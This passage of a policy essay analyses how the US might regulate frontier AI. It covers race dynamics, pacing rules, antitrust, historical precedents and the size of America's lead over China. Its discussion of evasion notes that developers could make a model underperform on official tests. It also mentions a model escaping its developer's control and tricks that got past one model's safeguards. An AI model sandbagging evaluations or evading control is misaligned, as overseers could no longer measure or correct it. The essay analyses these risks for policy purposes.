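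An expiry clause ends a rule unless legislators renew it. Congress Docket notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal programme would end after seven years. In the Great American AI Act draft, the override of state laws would expire, after three years according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Expiry suits an override because it returns power to the states if the federal system disappoints. It is riskier for reporting duties, since Congress can let a useful law lapse by accident. A 2015 law protecting companies that shared information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to restore it temporarily.

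Delegated authority lets the agency update technical details itself. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He would rely on competing verifiers, but someone still has to update what they verify. Khan points out that an American agency cannot rewrite binding rules at will. It must take public comments and give reasons, which gives developers time to plan and makes it harder for them to influence the agency in private.

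Congress could allow faster changes while keeping the rulemaking procedure. An urgent update, such as adding a new kind of reportable incident, could take effect immediately but would lapse after 180 days unless the agency had taken comments and issued a final rule by then. The agency could relax a rule in the same way if reports showed that it was not identifying anything useful.

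## Restraining a race among developers in one country

Even well-designed rules fail if a developer gains more by breaking them than by following them. Much of that gain comes from launching before more careful rivals, so each developer can want the whole industry to be more careful and still cut its own safety work.

### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or to cut safety work. The invented scores below stand for everything a developer cares about, including its profits, its reputation and its wish to avoid accidents:

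| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 5 | 2 |
| Developer cuts safety | 8 | 3 |

A developer that cuts safety gets a payoff of 8 instead of 5 if its rival is careful, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival cuts too. Both developers therefore cut safety and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading American developers.

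An agency can change the scores by fining developers that cut safety. The expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine:

| Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both developers still cut safety |
| Between 1 and 3 | One cuts and the other is careful |
| Above 3 | Both are careful |

If the agency detects half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 6 points to keep both developers careful. If it detects one in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 points. At $100 million a point, that is more than $3 billion, far above the fine under the FRONTIER Act for most offences lasting a month.

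A fine in the middle range can leave a developer that obeys the rules worse off than one that breaks them. With an expected fine of 2, if one developer cuts safety while the other is careful, the first gets 6 and the second gets 2. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to be careful half the time, so both are careful only a quarter of the time.

If the agency has the power to hold back a model until the developer has run the skipped tests, it can use that power instead of raising the fine, because skipping tests would no longer bring an earlier launch. But the agency has to notice the missing tests before the launch, which again depends on inspection.

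The game is too pessimistic in one respect, because it covers a single launch and developers compete over many. Suppose each developer promises to be careful for as long as the other is, and to cut safety permanently after any violation. A developer that breaks the promise gains 3 points once, then loses 2 points in every later round. It has no incentive to break the promise if it values each round at least 60 per cent as much as the one before.

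A mutual promise of restraint works only if developers can see each other's violations and expect to keep competing. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear retaliation. Laboratory experiments also suggest that meeting these conditions does not guarantee cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. When the threat of retaliation could not sustain cooperation, it collapsed as players gained experience, but cooperation sometimes stayed low even when the threat could sustain it.

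### What the race models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that its AI works equals its safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

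A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With *n* teams, these effects balance when:

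*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With *µ* at 2, *e* at 1 and five teams, *s* is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The paper's formulas give these results for *µ* = 2:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
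| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with hostility between teams and usually with the number of teams. It also rises when teams learn about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. Without any such information, teams take a moderate level of care.

There are exceptions in which adding teams lowers the risk. If *µ* is 4, hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

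Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but an agency that did so would replace the race with a more powerful company. Their more useful result is about what rivals know about each other's capabilities. Promises to be careful depend instead on what rivals know about each other's safety work, so an agency could publish whether developers had completed their safety tests but keep the abilities of unreleased models confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes something close to this for automated AI research, with developers filing confidential quarterly reports with the federal government, based on figures that auditors can check.

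The Anh Han and colleagues asked whether a government should regulate a race at all, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, developers advance step by step towards a large prize. Those that skip safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and developers gradually copy whatever strategy earns more. When the prize is near, the results depend on the chance of a setback:

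- If the chance is high, developers are careful out of self-interest and a rule adds little.
- If it is low, skipping precautions does more good than harm, so a rule makes society worse off.
- In between, skipping precautions benefits each developer but harms everyone together, and regulation helps.

When the prize is distant, society can sometimes gain if developers take more risks. This is a serious argument against applying the same strict rule to every AI project. The argument is weaker where a catastrophe is possible, because a developer that bears only part of the damage may take too little care even when the risk is high.

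Neither model includes the inspectors. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han added them in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), which examines how a government should pay private regulators that compete to check AI companies. Paying these regulators a bounty for every violation they catch can backfire if developers behave well only when their inspector is competent.

Suppose better testing tools cost an inspector $2 million a year. An inspector that buys them has no violations to find, so it earns no bounty and loses $2 million. One that doesn't buy them misses the many violations that occur, so it also earns no bounty but loses nothing. Inspectors therefore stop buying the tools.

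The paper recommends paying inspectors regularly and withholding the money if they miss a violation they should have found. In another invented example, inspectors are paid $5 million a year, and a good one keeps $3 million after buying the tools. A poor one, which doesn't buy them, expects less than $3 million only if officials discover more than 40 per cent of its failures. The scheme therefore still needs the repeat inspections that worked in Gujarat.

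All three models use assumed payoffs rather than data from developers. They leave out stolen AI models, employees who quit in protest and officials who misjudge the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* also has a single winner, whereas several AI companies can sell competing products for years.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of a game in which participants played governments and AI companies. The organisers often saw races destabilise the game, and they saw players struggle to maintain agreements. These are the organisers' own observations, with no comparison group, so they show what can happen but not how often it would.

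### Voluntary commitments under competition

If the prisoner's dilemma describes real developers, they should weaken their safety promises when rivals catch up. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments within two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, but public examples fit its claim:

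- In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change.
- In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report. The company described the early version as experimental.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

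OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned rivals when they revised their commitments, as the game would predict. But developers wrote their early commitments before they knew what the models would be like, so some revisions may reflect better information.

But there is also evidence that developers sometimes slow down. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, Axios reported. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

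Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that caution can benefit a developer. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the two-developer game, it would raise the score for being careful. A developer with a lead, a loyal workforce or cautious customers can therefore put more effort into safety than the simple version of the game implies.

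A developer might accept stricter limits if its rivals had to do the same, but how much stricter is uncertain. As a rough indication, Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days on its own before a much stronger model may help build the next, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

### Why developers can't simply agree

Developers might escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models, or to spend less on improving them, would limit competition much as an agreement to delay any other product would.

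Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, and a trade association could not decide that competition itself was too dangerous.

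The government has also pursued companies for slowing down a technology together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled the case. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would differ from the one alleged there because its purpose would be to make the product safer. But if the agreement were private, the public could not tell which kind of delay it was, and companies could use either kind to protect their profits.

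Developers can cooperate in some ways that are much less risky, such as sharing details of an attack on their computers or developing a common test that each company remains free to use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A legislature can solve the antitrust problem by imposing the same limit on every developer, because a company that obeys a federal statute isn't conspiring with its rivals. Congress could also exempt agreements among developers from antitrust law for a fixed period if the agency has approved and published them. The exemption should cover safety measures and exclude prices, wages and the division of customers. Otherwise, developers could use meetings about safety to settle commercial questions.

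### How early aviation companies sought regulation

American aviation companies faced a similar problem in the early 1920s. Anyone could buy a surplus military aircraft and sell rides in it without a licence or an inspection. Customers had trouble telling careful operators from reckless ones, so crashes frightened passengers and insurers away from both. States had also begun to write their own rules.

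Established aviation companies asked the federal government to intervene. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, said aviation was the only industry he knew of that wanted government regulation. After several years of failed bills, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The Commerce Department began to license pilots, certify aircraft as safe to fly and investigate accidents.

In terms of the game, an operator that cut safety had been damaging the whole industry's reputation, and the licence made that harder. This shows that companies can have an honest reason to ask for regulation, even if some also hoped it would drive out cheap competitors.

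Two differences weaken the comparison between aviation and AI. The government subsidized the airlines as well as regulating them, by building lighted routes and other navigation aids. Inspectors could also already check whether a wing was strong enough, while AI testers are still working out what to measure. Aviation is a better precedent for minimum standards than for a limit on how fast a technology may improve.

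### Proposals for a speed limit

A pacing rule targets the race directly by limiting how soon a developer can move on, which gives it less reason to skip safety work to finish early. The idea gained support in July 2026, when employees of several developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

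The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. According to an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google's AI business had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

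The main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then do the same faster. The evidence that this has begun is mixed. The Institute for Progress reported in August that Anthropic's tests showed faster progress since its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration. According to The Straits Times, the outside tester METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

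Proposals differ in what they would limit:

| Proposal | Limit | What inspectors would measure |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Bounds on how fast capabilities may grow, set by the federal testing centre | Test scores over time |
| Amodei's speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next | The date training ended and what the model does afterwards |
| AI Futures Project, by computing power | For example, at least 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research that developers publish | How developers use their chips |
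| AI Futures Project, by age of model | Only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier may automate AI research | Which model each research team uses |

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out four proposals. The table includes two of them, a temporary pause on improving models and a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The wording of such a limit matters a great deal, because 1 per cent a month adds up to more than 11 per cent a year.

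Amodei's plan would also bar developers from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. He opposes a pause because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. But he argues that even an extra year or two would help, since models are now capable enough for researchers to learn from their faults.

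### How much a waiting period would slow research

During a wait, a developer can continue research with its older models. Suppose the next model needs 180 more days of research at the old model's speed, and the new model would make that research *r* times as fast. A wait of *W* days then delays the next model by:

*delay = W × (1 − 1 ÷ r)*

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
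|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule delays research only slightly if new models add little to it, and by almost the rule's full length if they add a lot. This is useful because nobody knows how strong self-improvement will be. Someone who doubts that it will happen can accept the rule and expect little delay.

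The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540.

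The formula also fails if the older models can finish developing the next model before the wait ends. A fixed wait then restrains the developer less as research speeds up, so the agency would have to lengthen the wait or also limit capability growth.

### What inspectors would measure and how developers could evade it

Khan points out that there is still no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would have to use substitute measures, and developers could exploit the differences between those measures and what the law is meant to limit.

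One difficulty with a waiting period is determining when training ends. A developer might declare a model unfinished while its researchers use it every day. The statute could forbid research use until the wait is over, and count the wait from the developer's last change to the model's weights. But then every safety repair that changes the weights would restart the wait, giving the developer a reason to delay repairs. The agency could exempt small repairs that it has checked.

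Developers could also avoid the wait by exploiting the definition of a "much stronger" model. If the wait applies only to models at least 10 per cent better than the last one, eight successive models that are each 9 per cent better would nearly double the score without triggering a wait. Inspectors should compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Developers would also argue about what counts as AI research. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts the new model's safety and security work. But a tool that finds faults in a model can also help engineers make it more capable, so a developer could move useful research into an exempt team. Lifland and colleagues propose that developers publish nearly all the code and results from their required safety research. A company would then gain little by hiding a valuable discovery in that research, because its rivals would read it. However,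 some security research is too dangerous to publish.

A developer could also have the new model write training data or research plans and give them to an older model. If the law only stops a company from using its own new model, the developer could rent a rival's newest one. The ban should cover the new model's output and any frontier model still in its waiting period, whoever built it. To enforce this, the agency would need records of which models each research team used, and probably evaluators working inside the company.

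Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on computing power are fairly easy to game, though they look simpler because inspectors can count chips. A limit set as a share of computing power also grows with the company. A developer allowed to use 5 per cent of its chips to improve its models can triple the number used for that research by tripling its total. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues would adjust the shares when tests show that capabilities are growing too fast.

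Bounds on capability growth come closest to the goal, but they depend on capability tests. A developer could make a model underperform on an official test, or improve skills that the index does not include. Keeping test questions secret would help, as would comparing official scores with the model's performance in the company's own research.

The agency also has to decide whether to limit each company's progress separately or set one ceiling for all of them. Suppose the leading model scores 160 and a rival's scores 150. If each developer may gain 10 points a year, the leader can keep its advantage, whereas a shared ceiling of 170 lets the rival catch up. Armstrong and colleagues found that a close race can be dangerous. The danger is smaller if neither company can pass the ceiling by cutting back on safety.

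California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, may be an early test of these choices. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore cover Cedar, the invented company with no revenue.

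The waiting period in SB 27 would start from the last change to a model's weights, and the limits would apply from April 2027. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses it but expects very good objections to its main provisions. He says that a year earlier he would have worried about officials applying such a law badly or too aggressively.

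### The objection that pacing protects the leaders

In December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". When Amodei asked for binding rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Sacks is also sceptical about recursive self-improvement. Leicht summarises Sacks's alternative as spending more computing power on products and less on a process that might become uncontrollable.

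Whether a pacing rule favors the leading developer depends on its details. If every frontier developer may improve by the same amount each year, the leader stays ahead. If the rule imposes a waiting period only on models that advance the frontier, the leader has to stop while followers continue, and a developer may try to stay just behind the frontier. IFP therefore asks that pacing measures not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. It would also set thresholds in advance, so that restrictions begin only if particular kinds of automated research prove dangerous.

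Congress can make regulatory capture harder by leaving developers below the frontier free to catch up, and by having the agency's own staff set the thresholds. The agency should publish how much each rule changes the gap between the leading developers and the rest. It should also ask developers for evidence that they used the extra time to fix faults.

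## Regulating while foreign rivals continue

A rule that slows all American developers equally still leaves developers in Beijing free to continue. Opponents of a national agency therefore argue that it would only let foreign developers take the lead. In their view, those developers would build the same dangerous models a few months later, and the country that regulated would have weaker defences against the models and less say over how anyone uses them. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down for roughly this reason.

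For accidents, the argument depends on a simple sum:

*net reduction in risk = reduction at home − increase abroad*

Suppose, with invented figures, that domestic developers create a 3 per cent yearly chance of a disaster and foreign developers a 1 per cent chance. A rule that halves the domestic risk removes 1.5 percentage points. If foreign developers then take over some of the frontier work and their risk doubles, the total risk still falls by half a point. The rule increases the total risk only if the foreign risk rises by more than 1.5 points. Military rivalry is a separate problem, because a government that expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else may accept more accidents to stay ahead.

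The objection is much weaker against some of the agency's powers than others. Reporting an incident takes a developer days at most. Security rules for model weights protect a lead, since a rival that steals the weights catches up immediately. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other states can steal the weights. The powers that could lose a country its lead are those that stop or slow development, such as long holds and pacing rules.

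How much a country loses by using them alone depends on five conditions:

- **The size of the lead.** A country two years ahead can afford a delay that would put one with a two-month lead behind.
- **Control of scarce inputs.** Rivals cannot use the delay to catch up if they lack something they need, such as advanced chips.
- **Access to the home market.** Foreign companies may follow a country's rules in order to sell there.
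- **How easily the work moves abroad.** A rule achieves little if developers can escape it by opening an office in another country.
- **Whether rivals fear the same harm.** A government that expects to suffer from an accident has its own reasons for caution.

Biologists and their governments have faced most of these conditions since the 1970s.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They had no authority over anyone, but researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists and many of them from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to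 put off a few. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

The National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into the 1976 guidelines for its grant holders, which it began to relax in 1979. Britain set up a parallel body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, in 1976. Its members included trade unionists representing laboratory workers, and it reviewed experiments one at a time. From 1978, British regulations required all laboratories, including private ones, to notify the group, so they covered more than the American guidelines. In 1979 the group adopted a new way of scoring risk proposed by the biologist Sydney Brenner, and many experiments moved to lighter precautions. The two countries tightened and relaxed their rules at about the same time, and neither tried to win research by undercutting the other.

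Some work did move abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria. The guidelines required the most secure type of laboratory for this, so the team flew to England to use one at Porton Down, a military research site, but rat DNA contaminated the experiment. Meanwhile Genentech, a California start-up, built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines did not bind private companies and were less strict for synthetic DNA. In September, Genentech and its partners announced that they had made human insulin. The rules had shifted the work to a different method and from a university to a company, but an American company still succeeded first.

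This is encouraging evidence for a regulator, but with large reservations. Biologists in different countries shared the same fear, read the same journals and depended on a few public funders, and hardly anyone had yet invested much money in the technology. The strict phase lasted only about three years and the feared accident never came, so nobody knows whether the cooperation would have survived a long and expensive restriction. It also did not stop the Soviet Union from building up a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering during the 1970s, although the country had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons.

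### Britain's embryo regulator

Britain went further with human embryos and created a permanent licensing agency. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1984, a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that embryo research should continue under licence, with a limit of 14 days. A bill to ban the research won a large majority in Parliament at an early stage in 1985 but ran out of time. Parliament eventually followed the committee's recommendation in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

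The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority opened in 1991. It inspects clinics and laboratories, and working on human embryos without its licence is a crime. A research team has to show that its project serves one of the purposes listed in law and that it needs to use embryos. The Authority cannot license anyone to keep an embryo past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, if that comes earlier. Officials use judgement in deciding which projects to allow, but inspectors can check whether a laboratory has kept an embryo past the 14-day limit.

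Research continued under these licences, and some of it went further than other countries allowed. In 2001 Parliament added research into serious disease to the permitted purposes, which allowed work on embryonic stem cells, the cells from which every tissue grows. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge that year because Britain offered more support. In 2016 the Authority let Kathy Niakan's team in London edit the genes of embryos for research. Stable licensing can therefore attract work from abroad, because scientists and investors know what the law permits and have some protection from a sudden ban.

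However, the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers for its first 25 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then stopped. The New York team stopped because scientists' own international guidelines had adopted the limit, even though no federal law required it. Researchers have since pressed for more time, and the Authority has proposed 28 days. An AI limit would affect developers much sooner than this one affected biologists.

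Rivals also shared some of the fear. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China tightened its laws, even though no treaty required it to and the government had a strong interest in leading the field.

### What the American stem-cell limits cost

The clearest measurement of what a country loses by restricting itself comes from embryonic stem-cell research. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal money for this research to cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still create new lines with private or state money.

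*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect of this policy. It used citations to measure how often American and foreign scientists built on key early papers on human embryonic stem cells before and after 2001. A fall in the American count might have had some other cause, such as a general slowdown in American biology, so the paper made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that scientists had discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not apply to. A general slowdown should have appeared in both fields.

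American output in stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent short of the expected level. But most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered while the policy was still in force. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery, since they could find other money or work with colleagues whose governments had not restricted them.

The study supports both sides of the argument. A moderate restriction quickly reduced the leading country's output to more than a third below its expected level, while foreign scientists kept working. The loss was temporary, but it fell mostly on weaker institutions, which suggests that an AI rule could leave fewer organizations at the frontier even if the country kept its lead. However, citations measure research rather than products, and a few lost years could matter more in AI, where models improve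 every few months.

### How one country's rules reach others

A country with a large market can sometimes make its rules apply abroad without a treaty. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California's limits on car exhaust were stricter than those elsewhere, but Californians bought too many cars for manufacturers to ignore the state's market. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for American customers, then supported stricter limits in Europe, partly because their French and Italian rivals would find those limits harder to meet.

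In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explained when the EU can get companies to follow its rules worldwide. The EU needs a large market and officials able to enforce a strict rule, and the rule must target people or things that cannot leave, such as Europe's consumers. Making one product for the whole world must also be cheaper for the company than making a separate European version. The company then follows the European rule everywhere and may lobby its own government to impose the rule on its competitors.

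Frontier AI partly fits this description. A developer trains one model for all its customers, so a rule about training or weight security affects users everywhere. But the developer can easily launch the finished model in different countries on different dates. Suppose a developer earns $8 billion a year in Europe, again an invented figure. It would gladly spend $50 million on documents to keep that income. But if Europe required a 60-day hold, the developer could launch in America at once and make only Europeans wait. Market access therefore spreads cheap duties, such as testing and record-keeping, much better than it spreads delays.

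Early experience with the EU's AI Act is consistent with this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice in 2025, and the safety work they do under it covers the same models they sell elsewhere. Meta refused to sign, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. South Korea's law borrows the European idea of stricter duties for riskier systems, but its maximum fine is only about $20,000. Companies have also withheld products. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its next image-handling models out of the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable, although its main dispute was over privacy law.

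Foreign pressure has also influenced the EU. In November 2025, after complaints from industry and the US government, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI only since August 2026, so the harder test, whether it will enforce the rules against them, is still to come.

European regulators have little power over a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights, because the company may have no office or revenue in Europe and Europeans can download the model anyway. An American agency would have the same problem. It could require cloud companies to test a foreign model before hosting it for American customers, which would cover most businesses, but it couldn't stop a criminal from running a copy at home.

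### How far ahead American developers are

Most measurements of the American lead compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary models that American companies sell access to. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. A single reading can therefore mislead by a month or more. Since January 2026 the average gap on Epoch AI's index of general capability has been four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the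 tasks that models can complete.

The lead is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months for two other Chinese models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so this lead may be shrinking.

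Some evidence suggests the true lead is larger than public scores imply. An earlier analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the overall American lead at six to nine months.

GLM-5.3 shows how defenders can use such a lead. Anthropic had limited its first model with comparable hacking skills, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 security holes in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese model could also build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per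 cent of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

Restricting one country's release did not stop the ability from spreading, but it gave defenders a few months to prepare. If defenders cannot use a model while its release is on hold, the country loses part of its lead and gains little.

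### What a 90-day halt would use up

Suppose all American developers stopped improving their models for 90 days while Chinese ones continued:

*lead left = lead now − days halted × rival's speed*

A rival's speed is 1 if it makes as much progress in a day as the leader once did. The last column below uses the pacing rule from the previous section instead of the halt. In that section, a 90-day waiting period delayed research by 18 days if new models made research 1.25 times as fast.

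| Measure of the lead | Lead now | After a 90-day halt, rival keeps pace | After a 90-day halt, rival at half speed | After an 18-day delay, rival keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (Raschka) | 93 days | 3 days | 48 days | 75 days |
| General index (Epoch AI) | About 122 days | 32 days | 77 days | 104 days |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 183 to 213 days | 93 to 123 days | 138 to 168 days | 165 to 195 days |

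If rivals keep pace, the halt uses up almost all of the three-month lead but leaves just over half of the lead in cybersecurity.

These figures probably overstate the loss. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead may be longer than the public one. Chinese developers also learn from American models, partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. During a halt they would have no newer American models to copy and might slow down. American developers also would not have worked at full speed for all 90 days without a halt. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of this delay.

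Other omissions make a halt look less harmful than it could be. Some Chinese developers may have unreleased models that are better than their open ones. A halted American company still pays for its chips, and it may permanently lose customers and researchers. If AI is already speeding up AI research, 90 days next year could bring far more progress than 90 days did last year, and a rival that crossed some threshold first might be hard to catch.

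A country can also win back lost time. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It would then gain 0.9 days on its rival every day and recover the 90 lost days in 100 days. But if computing power gave such a steady advantage, the American lead should be growing quickly, and the British cybersecurity figures suggest the reverse. A follower needs less computing power to keep up than a leader needs to stay ahead, because copying takes less work than discovery.

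A statute could tie the agency's powers to the size of the lead over foreign rivals. It could, for example, allow a general halt of up to 90 days only if the measured lead was at least twice as long as the halt, and otherwise limit the agency to delays for particular faults. The Commerce Department's testing centre already evaluates Chinese models and could measure the gap with private tests. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were, so the agency should not rely on their estimates. It should also keep the power to stop an individual dangerous model whatever the lead, since a model that escapes its developer's control gives its owner no advantage.

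### Chips and where developers can work

Advanced chips are the most important scarce input to frontier AI, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Estimates of the American advantage in total computing power range from about seven times in Wang's essay to nine in Parrack and ten in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

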